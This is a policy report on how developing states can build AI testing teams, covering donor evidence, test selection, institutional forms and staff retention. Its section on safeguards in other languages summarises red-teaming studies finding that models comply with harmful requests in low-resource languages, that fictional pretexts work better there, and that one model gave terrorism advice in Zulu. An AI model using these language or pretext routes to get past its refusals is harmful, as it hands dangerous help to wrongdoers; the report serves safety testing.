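British, American and Australian records, which measure delivery best, are good evidence that donors can deliver courses, draft laws and advice in dozens of countries, largely as planned. The evidence is equally good that delivery is a poor guide to results. British reviewers repeatedly gave high scores for outputs while doubting the outcomes, and in the Argentine trial, offering training changed almost nothing.

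The claim that assistance with laws and investigations leads to more arrests and convictions has weaker support. It depends mainly on an internal American evaluation and on results from a few priority countries, which may have been the most likely to improve even without assistance. The link between national capacity and better use of technology is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence of cause and effect. The evidence that practising with feedback helps comes from one trial, which found a difference of two percentage points.

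It is unknown whether foreign assistance raises a country's capacity by more than the country would have managed alone, or whether higher capacity reduces the number of successful attacks. None of these evaluations reports what remained in a partner state several years after the support ended, or what it cost to achieve a given improvement. The programmes may still have worked, but a donor that copies them for AI would be using a widely funded method that has hardly been tested.

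## Deciding what a state should test itself

A new testing team might have ten people, and a single evaluation can take them weeks or months of writing requests, adjusting prompts and marking answers by hand. They can answer only a few questions a year, so someone has to choose which ones. For each question, a government can run the test itself, share the work with other states, or rely on a foreign institute and check its results.

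### Four criteria

The criteria below are a proposal rather than an established procedure. They work best on narrow questions. "AI and crime" is too broad, because a state should test some parts of it itself and leave others to evaluators abroad.

The best reason for a state to run a test itself is that the result depends on local language, law or institutions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the Network in which Canadian staff marked answers in Cantonese. One request tested whether a model would help somebody breach the copyright in T. S. Eliot's work. But Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer was legal there and could pass, though the same answer could fail in another country.

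Some tests need secret knowledge or privileged access, such as classified information about weapons or a version of the model without its usual refusals. A state that has neither would probably put a lot of effort into a poor test, and should usually leave such tests to an institute that has both.

The harm a wrong answer could cause also matters, but it isn't enough to decide whether a state should run a test itself. When a mistake could be very harmful, a government should want a second opinion, but not necessarily a first one from its own new team. An inexperienced team that wrongly calls a model safe may do more harm than having no team, because officials may stop looking for problems.

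Finally, a state may not need to test something that somebody else already tests, but it is easy to overestimate the overlap. A foreign institute's test of "fraud" may have used English messages about American banks and a model that few people in the partner state use. Before the staff cross a question off their list, they should check which model, languages and tasks the foreign test covered.

When the criteria conflict, it usually helps to split the question, because part of it may depend on local knowledge while the rest is the same everywhere.

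### How well safeguards hold in other languages

A large part of the argument for local testing is that many models that refuse a harmful request in English do not refuse it in Hausa or Telugu. Studies from 2026 find this gap, though its size varies enormously from one model to another.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison for Africa. It used a language model to write scenarios set in particular African countries, with harmless and harmful requests for each. Translation software put the requests into ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu, and native speakers corrected and labelled them. A second language model then scored how safely ten models handled each request. The table gives six of the results, on a scale from 0 to 100.

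| Model | African languages | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (closed) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (open-weight) | 47.1 | 66.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B (open-weight) | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 |

A team needs to find out which models people in its country use. The best closed model has almost no gap, so a state that tested only that one might conclude that language hardly matters. But local companies and ministries may well build their services on small open-weight models, which are cheap to run. The top score also deserves some caution, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the marking, is from the same family as the top-scoring model.

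A model can score low without having helped a wrongdoer. Azime and colleagues found many cases of "incidental non-assistance", in which the answer was useless because the model could barely write the language. A tester who counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal will overestimate how safe the model is. This accidental protection will presumably disappear as models get better at the language, and in some cases it already has. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives an example of a Mistral model complying with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

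*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) covers 23 languages and finds that models often answer harmful requests in less-used languages while still answering harmless ones normally. In most of the languages, harmful and harmless requests could be told apart well from the models' internal activity, with a score above 0.85 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models therefore have the information needed to refuse, and the weakness seems to come mainly from not acting on it rather than from misunderstanding the request. If this is right, such failures are worth reporting to developers, who may be able to fix them without teaching the model the language again.

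Other results are worse. According to *LSR* (2026), a test of West African languages, a model that is 90 percent safe in English may comply with 45 to 65 percent of harmful requests in those languages, though elsewhere the paper puts the failure rate at 35 to 55 percent. Excuses such as "for a historical novel" rarely worked in English but worked more often in the other languages, so an English-only test would miss the problem. In South Asia, *IndicSafe* (2026) put 6,000 requests to ten models in 12 languages and classed 18.7 percent of the answers as unsafe. The choice of model mattered a great deal here too, since the Qwen model gave unsafe answers 49.5 percent of the time.

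The Network's own tests found smaller differences between languages. Vij and colleagues tested two open-weight models in ten languages, and the results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. Less-used languages did not consistently have the worst results. Hidden or manipulative instructions succeeded against one of the models 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. Both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points.

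A later exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents behaved acceptably in about 40 percent of English tasks, slightly more often than in other languages, though only one of the two models showed this advantage. With 156 tasks per model in each language, a result near 40 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

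Overall, the evidence supports testing in local languages, because nobody can infer a model's behaviour in Kiswahili from its English score or from another model's Kiswahili score. Models are not always less safe in local languages.

### Three cases

| | Fraud messages in Kiswahili | Help with biological weapons | Scoring of welfare claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on local language, law or institutions? | Heavily | Only for refusals in local languages | Entirely |
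| Needs secret knowledge or privileged access? | No | Both | Only records that the government should hold |
| Cost of a wrong answer | Many thefts, mostly small | Unlikely but possibly enormous | Families lose help they need |
| Does anyone else test it? | A little | Yes | Almost never |
| Choice | Share, and add local tasks | Rely on others and check | Test at home |

Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda all use Kiswahili, so they would waste money by each building a Kiswahili fraud test from nothing. But their banks, payment services and tax offices differ, and a convincing fake notice has to imitate the real ones. The three could write and mark one set of requests together, and each could add 50 or 100 about its own institutions.

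Kenyan staff have shown that a country without a frontier lab can write original tests. They wrote ten fraud tasks, on phishing and impersonation among other things, for the agent exercise that Seah and colleagues describe. Ten tasks are too few to measure much, since one changed outcome moves the result by 10 percentage points.

A state also needs local staff to mark the answers. In the Network's earlier exercise, a Kiswahili answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the model marking it recorded no refusal. In the agent exercise, automated marks differed from human marks most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A state that left its fraud test to a foreign institute with no Kiswahili speakers might get a precise but wrong number.

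A foreign result on whether a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons should apply in Nairobi as well as in London, because biology is the same everywhere. To run the test, a team needs a secure way to store the answers, specialists who know which details would make a real difference to an attacker, and preferably a version of the model without its safeguards. Few states without a frontier lab have these, and a government that tried to assemble them would create a new security risk.

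A state that relies on a foreign institute's tests still has work to do. Officials can check which version of the model the institute tested, whether its safeguards were switched on, and whether the developer could edit the report. They can compare results from two institutes, or ask one of them to brief a specialist with security clearance on the parts it cannot publish. They should also plan for late results, since even the British institute can lose access to new American models.

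A state can test for itself whether a model refuses in the local language the same obviously dangerous requests that it refuses in English. The requests need no more detail than a newspaper reader could supply. The testers only have to notice when the model does not refuse, and tell the developer and a specialist institute in confidence. They do not have to judge whether an answer would work. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) mentions such a failure in an older model, GPT-4, which gave advice on committing terrorism when the request was in Zulu.

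An algorithm that scores welfare claimants is more often a statistical model trained on the state's own records than a frontier model, and no foreign institute has a reason to examine it. The closest documented case is an audit of a system that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country so that child-welfare offices can decide whom to help first. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the case without naming the country. Galdon Clavell and Magaard work with Eticas, the algorithm-auditing organisation that did the audit in 2019 and 2020.

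The model predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separated them from their family, but the developers presented the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. They had tried five targets and picked this one because the model could predict it best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, so the system was good at finding children who resembled the agency's past cases but poor at finding those the agency had always missed.

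The headline measure of accuracy was 0.94, which is the probability that the model ranks a child who was later separated above one who was not, if both are chosen at random. Despite this high figure, about 96 percent of the alerts would concern children who were not going to be separated, because separation is rare, at about 3 children in every 1,000, and the system flags the 5 percent with the highest scores. Out of 100,000 children, 300 would be separated and 5,000 flagged. The auditors found that the system caught 73 percent of separated children, which would be 219 of the 300, leaving 81 with no alert.

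The auditors also found that the system scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month although its developers had left that age group out of the training data. Children from indigenous communities got higher scores even though the model had no variable for indigenous status. A tester can find problems like these without powerful computers, but needs the data, the ministry's cooperation and a good understanding of how the agency works. The same checks would suit a model that scores welfare claimants for fraud, which might have learned to predict whom inspectors investigated in the past rather than who cheated.

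The institutions that commissioned the report received it in March 2020 and never published it. A state's own testing therefore needs some protection from the ministry that runs the system, because that ministry has the most to lose from a bad result.

### The dispute over what matters most

Galdon Clavell and Magaard would give systems like this one priority over frontier models. They count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years, and perhaps ten to fifteen on the strictest definition. They found no full audits for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new AI safety institutes will not close this gap, because governments designed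 them to study the most advanced models rather than how deployed systems affect people.

Eticas sells audits, and the paper calls for funders to make independent evaluation a condition of their money, which would create more work for such firms. Galdon Clavell is also president of an association of algorithmic auditors. Much of the evidence comes from the firm's own projects, and the count leaves out unpublished audits and lighter reviews, such as those a Chilean university has made of more than a dozen public-sector models. Even if the true figure were three times as high, it would be tiny compared with the number of systems in use.

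Their criticism of the institutes goes somewhat too far. The Network's joint exercises covered present harms such as fraud, privacy violations and leaks of personal data, in languages that developers tend to neglect. But the criticism is fair in one respect, because the testers examined models in artificial settings and did not find out what happened to people scored by deployed systems.

Wiaterek and colleagues argue for taking frontier risks seriously because an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological attack could hurt people in countries that had no part in building the model, and those with the weakest defences may suffer most. They think African leaders have paid more attention to bias than to other risks. They also warn that states outside international discussions will not hear about important dangers, because nobody will volunteer the information.

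This is a good argument for having people who understand frontier risks, but a weaker one for testing frontier models at home. A country badly exposed to an engineered disease may still be unable to make one less likely by repeating a British test with fewer experts. It might do more by preparing its hospitals and laboratories. The part about information is stronger, since a state with useful test results of its own, for instance on how safeguards fail in its languages, can offer them in exchange.

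Several African proposals cover both kinds of risk. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) discusses police surveillance, election deepfakes and lost call-centre jobs alongside long-term, potentially catastrophic risks. It proposes test sets for more than 25 African languages and an African AI safety institute that would test locally developed models and try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones. The African Union's 2024 strategy is similarly broad. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), it sorts risks into environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks and threats to African values. Segun and colleagues note that it also calls for rules on advanced systems.

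These proposals make sense for a continent, but they aren't specific enough for a team of ten to plan its work. The disagreement is easier to settle for one team than for the whole world, because the team only has to ask where its own work would make the most difference. Frontier risks may well be the larger danger, but other institutes already study them with better access, while hardly anybody will examine a country's welfare algorithm or test safeguards in its language unless that country does. A small team should probably spend most of its time on deployed systems and local-language safeguards, and have one or two people follow the foreign work on frontier risks.

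Galdon Clavell and Magaard also believe that the gap comes from a lack of funded demand, not a lack of skill. That view suits their business, but it is a useful warning for donors. If no ministry has to commission or act on a test, a programme can train evaluators who then have no tests to run.

### The case for pooling

A small state might do better not to build a testing team. Japan's institute planned to use evaluation work from elsewhere, and Japan is much richer than most of the states in question. Wiaterek and colleagues doubt that individual African countries can respond quickly enough, since recent recommendations allow 12 to 24 months or more for building national AI governance. They suggest a regional task force that would pool experts and money while countries develop their own plans. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* similarly suggests that stronger regional capacity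 may be worth more than isolated national institutes.

States that have the same question can save staff time by designing a test together. Suppose a good fraud test takes 30 weeks of staff time to design and another 5 to adapt to each country. Five countries would need 175 weeks if they worked separately, but only 55 if they shared the design. The pooled team could also afford a specialist whom none of the five could employ full time.

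But neither work offers evidence that regional teams test better than national ones, and pooling has drawbacks that the arithmetic leaves out. The members have to agree on what to test first, and the smaller languages may wait a long time. Segun and colleagues fear that technology companies will favour the African languages with the most commercial value, and a regional body under pressure to reach many people could easily do the same. A government may also refuse to send its welfare records to a body that answers to its neighbours.

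A lighter form of cooperation is for states to accept each other's test results. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) recommends mutual recognition of testing tools. It expects developing countries to cooperate loosely on particular issues, because their abilities and interests differ too much for them to act as a bloc. Accepting another state's results would suit a state that shares a language with a better-equipped neighbour.

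Even a state that pools nearly all its testing needs a few people of its own who can tell a good test from a bad one. Without them, it cannot explain to the regional team what it needs, or notice when a result does not apply to the model its ministries have bought. Three or four people may be enough for the smallest states.

### Taking stock before starting

Several organisations already publish assessments of how ready countries are for AI. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology takes a government through a questionnaire on its laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, publishes a Government AI Readiness Index, and the International Monetary Fund has an AI Preparedness Index. Cai and Guan use five headings: technological infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and institutions and regulation. Like the Oxford maturity model for cybersecurity,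 all of these describe a whole country. They can show a donor, for example, that a partner state has no data protection law.

They are much less useful for deciding whether a country can run a particular test. The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closest, because one of its 19 areas is safety, accuracy and reliability. Segun and colleagues, several of whom work at the centre that produces the index, report that only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity in this area. Only Kenya had evidence of all three kinds of activity the index covers: government frameworks, government actions, and work by others such as universities and charities. But part of Kenya's evidence was a passage in its Digital Masterplan saying that the country needed a future AI strategy, which shows an intention but doesn't show that Kenya can test anything.

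The data are also old. The researchers collected them between November 2021 and November 2023, so they missed South Africa's 2024 policy framework and almost everything governments have done since the first AI safety institutes opened.

A national score can mislead in both directions. Cai and Guan point out that all of Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6 percent of the American total. That would matter a lot to a team that wanted to run large open-weight models itself, but it matters very little for a fraud test that uses a closed model over the internet. A country with a low score may have a university group that has worked on its languages for years, while one with a high score may have signed a contract that stops it from examining its own welfare software.

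Taking stock one test at a time is more useful. For each candidate, the government should find out which system or model is in use, who runs it, who can give permission to examine it, what tests already exist, and who could write and mark the tasks. Even the first two may be hard to establish. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the researchers who listed the 234 Latin American algorithms usually could not tell which institution ran each one or whether it was still in use. Procurement records, complaints to ombudsmen and a survey of which chatbots people use would all help.

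A short trial would supply much of the remaining information. Azime and colleagues have published their requests, including a test set of 982 in Swahili, and a prospective team in Tanzania could spend a month running 200 of them on the model behind a popular local service. The team would learn whether it can afford access, how long native speakers take to mark the answers and how often two of them disagree. The government could then estimate realistically how many tests it could run in a year, and so how long its list should be.

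## Setting up the institution and keeping its staff

Once a government has a list of tests, it needs an institution to employ the people who will run them. The four realistic options are a national institute, a unit inside an existing regulator or cybersecurity agency, a university hub, and a body shared by several states. The table compares them, using judgements drawn from the cases below. Most of those cases are less than two years old, so the entries for speed are especially rough.

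| | National institute | Unit in a regulator or cyber agency | University hub | Regional body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Cabinet decision or new law | The host's existing law | Grant or contract from a ministry | Declaration or treaty between governments |
| Independence | Weak if it answers to the ministry that promotes AI | About the same as the host's | Strong on methods, weaker on money | Strong against any one government, but members must agree |
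| Cost | Highest, since it needs its own managers, lawyers and computers | Lowest | Low while it can borrow staff and buildings | Shared, plus a secretariat |
| Speed | One to three years | Months if the host already exists | Months | Years |
| Typical failure | The government announces it and never staffs it | The host moves testers to more urgent work | Researchers write papers that no official uses | Members hold meetings and run no tests |

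### National institutes

Kenya had no institute when it joined the Network at the launch in November 2024. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented the country, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. The institute still seems to be mainly a proposal. It is part of a draft policy on which the ICT ministry consulted the public from 21 July to 4 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation* (2026).

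Press accounts of the draft describe two different jobs for the institute. Techpoint Africa describes an independent technical centre that would test models, try to break their safeguards, run benchmarks and track incidents. The Star (2026) describes a body that would assess high-risk systems for bias, security and ethical compliance before wide deployment. The second job would take many more staff than a technical centre, which could start with ten people and choose its own tests. The institute would have to examine every high-risk system on somebody else's timetable, and it would probably need a law obliging companies to wait.

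By mid-2026 Kenya had created or proposed at least seven bodies to deal with AI: a Cabinet committee, a steering committee, a statutory council, a ministry secretariat, the safety institute, an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee. Only the Cabinet committee, which dates from 30 June 2026, clearly exists. According to *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from CIPIT at Strathmore University in Nairobi, the committee could settle questions of mandate and resources across government. It might start by deciding who tests AI systems, because the institute and the Commissioner could otherwise both claim the job.

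Kenya's five-year national AI strategy needs Sh152 billion (The Standard, *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*), but the institute's share is unclear. Kenya is also working with Australia, Britain and other countries on an AI safety declaration (Capital FM, *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*, 2026). The declaration may attract money, but Kenya's most useful asset is probably the staff who have already contributed to the Network's joint tests.

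India has gone further, mainly by working through other organisations. It announced its institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme. Universities, research bodies and companies join as partners and take on projects, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). Each partner must set up its own "cell" of the institute, according to a fundsforNGOs notice of the 2025 call for partners. This gives the institute access to experts it could not easily hire.

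The programme has chosen projects slowly and selectively. According to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, a call that opened in December 2024 drew more than 400 proposals, and the programme announced five winners ten months later. Tech Observer lists a deepfake detector called Saakshya among the selected projects. Building a detector is useful, but it is different from testing what a frontier model can do. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described the institute's tools and frameworks as under development.

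The IndiaAI Mission has about ₹104 billion over five years, but this also pays for computing power and Indian foundation models, so it is a poor guide to what the safety institute costs. Sharing a programme also creates a conflict of interest, because the officials responsible for the success of Indian models oversee the institute that should find the models' faults. A written right to publish results without the Mission's approval would help, as it might have helped the auditors of the Latin American child-welfare system.

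Malaysia and Brazil are harder to assess. An article republished by BIIA, a trade association for business information companies, says Malaysia followed the regional ASEAN network with its own AI safety institute, but gives no details of staff, budget or tests. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance at a law university in Delhi, includes Brazil in a survey of "existing and upcoming" institutes, so it is unclear whether Brazil has one yet. A donor should treat both institutes as largely nominal until it has seen a budget line, a named head, full-time testers and at least one finished test.

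### Units inside a regulator or cyber agency

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill would also create an independent AI Commissioner to carry out risk assessments, audits and checks on systems already in use, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, is sponsoring the bill, CIO Africa reports. It had not become law as of June 2026, and if it passes, officials will still have to write regulations defining which systems count as high-risk. A new regulator is therefore no faster to get running than a new institute.

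A state can set up an evaluation team faster inside an existing organisation. A free-standing institute of ten people needs a director, a finance officer, an IT administrator and probably a lawyer, so three or four of the ten may never run a test. A regulator or cyber agency already has these staff. Thailand took this route by expanding its AI Governance Centre into an AI Governance Practice Center, which according to BIIA works on training, risk testing and guidance.

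Cyber agencies have a good record as parts of larger organisations. India's national incident response team, CERT-In, sits inside the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, and Barmpaliou and Pawlak list it among the agencies that now lead their country's help to other countries. Such a team already has secure computers, contacts in companies and experience reporting faults confidentially. Yet Segun and colleagues found in 2025 that none of Africa's incident response teams hosted an AI safety institute or office.

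The drawback is that the host has other priorities. A cyber agency will reasonably move its AI testers onto frequent emergencies, such as attacks that shut down hospitals. Its managers may also prefer tests about hacking to tests of welfare software or of safeguards in Kiswahili. Reserving posts and money for AI testing would reduce both problems, although a determined manager can usually get round such rules. A unit inside a regulator also faces wariness from companies, as CFG expected the EU's AI Office would.

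### University hubs

A university can often start sooner than a ministry because it already has researchers, students and some computing power. It also has linguists, and native speakers who can mark answers in several languages. Wiaterek and colleagues suggest that a regional team should build on existing African groups such as the ILINA Program, Action Lab Africa and the Wits MIND Institute.

Universities reward new ideas, but a government often needs someone to rerun existing tests on new models, which is dull and hard to publish. A ministry that wants a university to do this work has to put it in the contract, with dates, a named official who will receive the results, and rules on who may see the model's dangerous answers. It should also expect the staff to change whenever a grant ends or a doctoral student graduates.

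India's cells spread this risk over many partners, so losing one would not stop all the work. But a cell of two or three people is fragile, and the central office has to persuade every cell to use comparable methods. A smaller country would probably do better with one university team of six than with three teams of two.

### Regional bodies

The ASEAN AI Safety Network has political backing but little public evidence of technical work. On 26 October 2025, Southeast Asian leaders adopted a declaration to establish it (ASEAN, 2025). Digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, and Malaysia's minister said the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). The US-ASEAN Business Council expected the secretariat to open early in 2026, under a governing council of senior officials. It is unclear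 whether it has opened.

The minister described its work as cooperation on capacity building, regulatory preparedness and safeguards, which need not involve running any tests. Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher quoted in BIIA's article, argues that Southeast Asian countries would have more influence if they bargained as one large market. A secretariat with no testers could still be useful by doing that bargaining, but somebody would have to tell it what to ask for.

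The Africa AI Council was also at an early stage when Wiaterek and colleagues described it in May 2025. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, initiated it, and a summit in Kigali endorsed it that April. Three partner organisations, including the Carnegie Endowment, were helping with its strategy and secretariat, but its agenda was not yet public. Its main purpose was to develop an African AI industry, and the researchers expected it to avoid calling for heavy regulation.

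They want the council to gather a working group of existing African experts before it sets up their proposed regional task force. The task force would become a forum for exchanging results as national units matured. Segun and colleagues instead propose a full African AI safety institute. Both plans were still proposals in 2025. A working group seems the better start, because it could begin with people who already have jobs and would cost little if it failed.

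One country can also open a centre and invite its neighbours to use it. Eswatini may be trying this with a new standards centre. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reports that the centre is meant to reduce African businesses' dependence on outside assessments. It is too early to know whether other countries will use it.

Cybersecurity has several regional centres of this kind, as Barmpaliou and Pawlak record:

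| Place | Year | Who set it up or paid | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok | 2018 | Japan, with Thailand's cyber agency helping to manage it | Trains officials and operators of critical infrastructure in Southeast Asia |
| Singapore | 2019 | Singapore | Research and training for Southeast Asia |
| Dakar | 2021 | France, with Senegal | Trains officials, mainly from West and Central Africa |
| Dominican Republic | 2022 | European Union | Expertise and training on cybersecurity and cybercrime for Latin America and the Caribbean |

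Each had a definite host and one main sponsor, so nobody had to wait for a dozen governments to agree on a shared budget. That is probably why they were set up and not just announced. It is much less clear what they have achieved beyond opening and running courses, because there seems to be no published evidence on how many trainees stayed in relevant jobs or whether their agencies handled attacks any better.

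All four mainly teach, so their users still need staff at home to apply the lessons. The Pacific Fusion Centre in Vanuatu, which Australia and the Pacific Islands Forum's members established in 2021, is closer to what the smallest states would need for AI, because it supplies them with analysis of security threats as well as training. A similar centre for AI could run tests on request, so an island government would not need enough work to occupy ten evaluators all year.

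### Building in stages

Small states have kept technical teams going in cybersecurity. Kleé Aiken of FIRST, the association of incident response teams, writes in GFCE's *Global Cyber Expertise Magazine* (2025) that many people once thought small countries could not maintain a national team. Aiken now sees "thriving ecosystems" of incident response in the Pacific and the Caribbean, and credits low-cost local approaches more than elaborate global frameworks. Aiken chairs the GFCE group that supports this work and gives no performance figures, so the article is stronger evidence that these teams can survive than that they do their job well.

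Countries that once asked for help with a national team now ask about teams for a single sector, such as energy, or for one infrastructure company. An AI programme could follow the same order, starting with one general team and later adding specialist testers in the central bank or health ministry.

The CSIRT community measures a team's progress with SIM3, the Security Incident Management Maturity Model. It scores a team from 0 to 4 on each of more than 40 items covering organisation, people, tools and processes. At level 0, nobody has thought about the item. At level 1, staff know what to do but haven't written it down. At level 2, they have written it down, and at level 3, the head of the team has formally approved it. At level 4, somebody above the head regularly checks that the team follows it.

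Suppose an AI tester finds that a popular chatbot gives dangerous answers in the national language. At level 1, only one senior colleague knows whom to call at the company, so the team loses that knowledge if the colleague resigns. At level 2, the name and the steps are in a file, and a new employee could make the call. For a team that loses staff often, the move from level 1 to level 2 is probably the most valuable one, and it costs almost nothing.

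GCSCC's worked example, which draws on SIM3 and FIRST's model of services, shows how to plan the stages. A project first provides policies, procedures, equipment and skills. The team then starts offering services such as handling incidents and warning about weaknesses.

An AI evaluation team might spend its first six months rerunning a published test and finding out why its results differ from the published ones. It could then write one small test for one ministry. After that it could offer a regular service, such as telling several ministries how the country's most popular chatbot changes whenever it gets a new model. The government could stop or change direction after each stage.

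Maturity scores measure only how well a team has organised itself. A team could have an approved and audited procedure for a benchmark that provides no useful information, so someone still has to check the tests.

### When trained people leave

Retention was one of the two problems that GAO heard about most often in its review of help given to partner states against cybercrime. The other was those states' lack of people, technology and money. American officials said that trained staff often leave for private companies that offer better pay or a higher position. International experts said that others are promoted or transferred within the police and do not train their replacements. Few agencies had a career path that rewarded people for staying, using their skills and teaching others.

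If a small team loses a share r of its staff each year, N × (1 − r)ᵗ of any N people trained at the same time will remain after t years. To keep P posts filled, the team has to hire r × P people every year.

| Share leaving each year | Remaining after three years, of 20 trained once | Hires needed each year to keep 12 posts filled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| 25 percent | 8.4 | 3.0 |
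| 40 percent | 4.3 | 4.8 |

The 25 percent rate is an assumption for illustration, and the true rate will vary with local salaries. At that rate, if a donor trains 20 people in the first year of a five-year project, about eight will remain after three years and about five at the end.

Replacing people also takes time. If each new evaluator needs six months to become useful, three hires a year mean losing 1.5 years of work, and the staff in the 12 posts do the work of about 10.5 people. The loss is larger still because experienced staff have to supervise the newcomers.

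Turnover is especially dangerous when only one person can do a particular job. At 25 percent annual turnover, the chance that a given person has left within three years is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 percent. If two people can run the team's computers, the chance that both have left is 33 percent, and with three people it is 19 percent. These figures assume that people leave independently and that nobody replaces them. Colleagues often follow each other to the same employer, so the risk may be higher. This is another reason to prefer one team of six to three teams of two.

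A ministry usually can't match a technology company's salaries, but it has cheaper ways to recruit and keep staff. It can promote technical staff without making them managers, which would address one of the complaints GAO recorded. It can hire every year instead of waiting until a vacancy is urgent. It can also ask people to stay for a fixed period after expensive training, though another employer that wants them badly enough may pay the penalty.

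Staff who leave can still be useful to the country. An evaluator who moves to the central bank may become the first person there who understands a test result, and one who joins a local university may train the next hires. Someone who moves to a lab in San Francisco is much harder to replace. A donor should therefore record where people go as well as how many leave.

Some training is wasted even when nobody resigns. GAO's interviewees described people who got onto courses through their political influence, and senior officials who would not let junior staff use new methods. One expert had trained police officers who had no computers, or no forensics lab with internet access. American agencies now often train senior officials first. Before paying for an AI course, a donor could ask what job the trainee will do, what equipment they will have, and whether their manager wants them to use what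 they learn.

### What is known about training methods

Research on cybersecurity education gives little help in choosing between teaching methods. A systematic review published in July 2026 covered 412 studies of courses, labs and other teaching. The reviewers could identify no assessment in 45.4 percent of them. Only 10.2 percent tested whether people could perform a task, and 11.4 percent used a knowledge test. Among the studies that did assess something, 94.2 percent used improvised measures or named no established one, so their results are hard to compare.

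The review also found no detectable increase between 2015 and 2025 in studies that could compare people before and after the teaching. It covers cybersecurity education in general, not donors' programmes, and a course without an assessment may still be good. But donors choosing between kinds of training will have to rely mostly on opinions about which works best.

Short courses are the easiest kind of training to organise, and they can reach dozens of people in a week. The best evidence on them is still the Argentine phishing trial, in which hardly anybody finished the online courses and practice with feedback worked somewhat better. This suggests that a course in AI evaluation should have participants run a real test and get feedback on their mistakes from somebody experienced. Short courses are probably better suited to officials who need to read test results than to staff who need to produce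 them.

Training of trainers is meant to keep a course running after the foreign experts leave. The closest thing to a proper test of it is the British Evaluation Academy's trial, which mainly measured participants' confidence and contacts. Trainers also leave, and if a programme prepares four trainers and loses a quarter of them each year, fewer than two will remain after three years. The approach seems safest for material that changes slowly, such as basic statistics or how to write a marking rubric. Methods for getting the best performance out of a new model may be out of date before the local trainer first teaches them.

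In a secondment, an evaluator works inside another institute for perhaps six months or a year. They can learn things manuals rarely cover, such as when to stop adjusting a prompt or how to argue with a developer about a result. No good study seems to have tested whether secondees perform better when they return. Secondment also has clear drawbacks. A team of ten loses a tenth of its staff, the host may keep a foreigner away from its most sensitive work, and the secondee may get a job offer abroad. Sending an expert to the partner state avoids some of these problems, but State Department officials told GAO that they struggled to find enough experts for cybercrime work, and AI evaluators are probably scarcer.

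Fellowships enlarge the pool of candidates an institute can hire from. India has awarded 686 fellowships to AI students at 178 institutions, according to Vikaspedia, an Indian public information site. The figure doesn't show how many fellows went on to work in government or test a model. A fellowship programme makes sense for a country that can wait three or four years for new staff, but it won't fill immediate vacancies.

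Pairing two institutions has the most support from practitioners. In GFCE's magazine, Aiken writes that long-term engagement and cooperation on operational work have made "the most meaningful and sustainable impact" in incident response. British reviewers of the Indo-Pacific cyber programme partly credited its better rating to relationships that its staff had built before training anyone. This evidence comes from experience rather than controlled comparison, and pairs that work badly together are presumably less likely to write about it. There is still good reason to believe it, because an agreement between two teams survives when individuals leave, and the stronger team can help to train each replacement.

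Singapore's and South Korea's institutes are already working together on a tool for identifying and managing AI agents, according to BIIA. A new, less well-equipped team would need a simpler shared task, such as rerunning one of its partner's old tests in a local language.

For a team of 12 that has to hire three people a year, a pairing that lasts at least three or four years is probably the best use of a donor's money. Each new hire could repeat an old test in their first months while somebody at the partner institute checks the work. The team could spare one person at a time for a secondment, and that person should write down what they learned before returning to normal work. The team should also give every new hire the same practical task on arrival and again after a year. With only three hires a year, the scores would show little at first, but the team would have more evidence about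 its own training than most of those 412 studies had about theirs.

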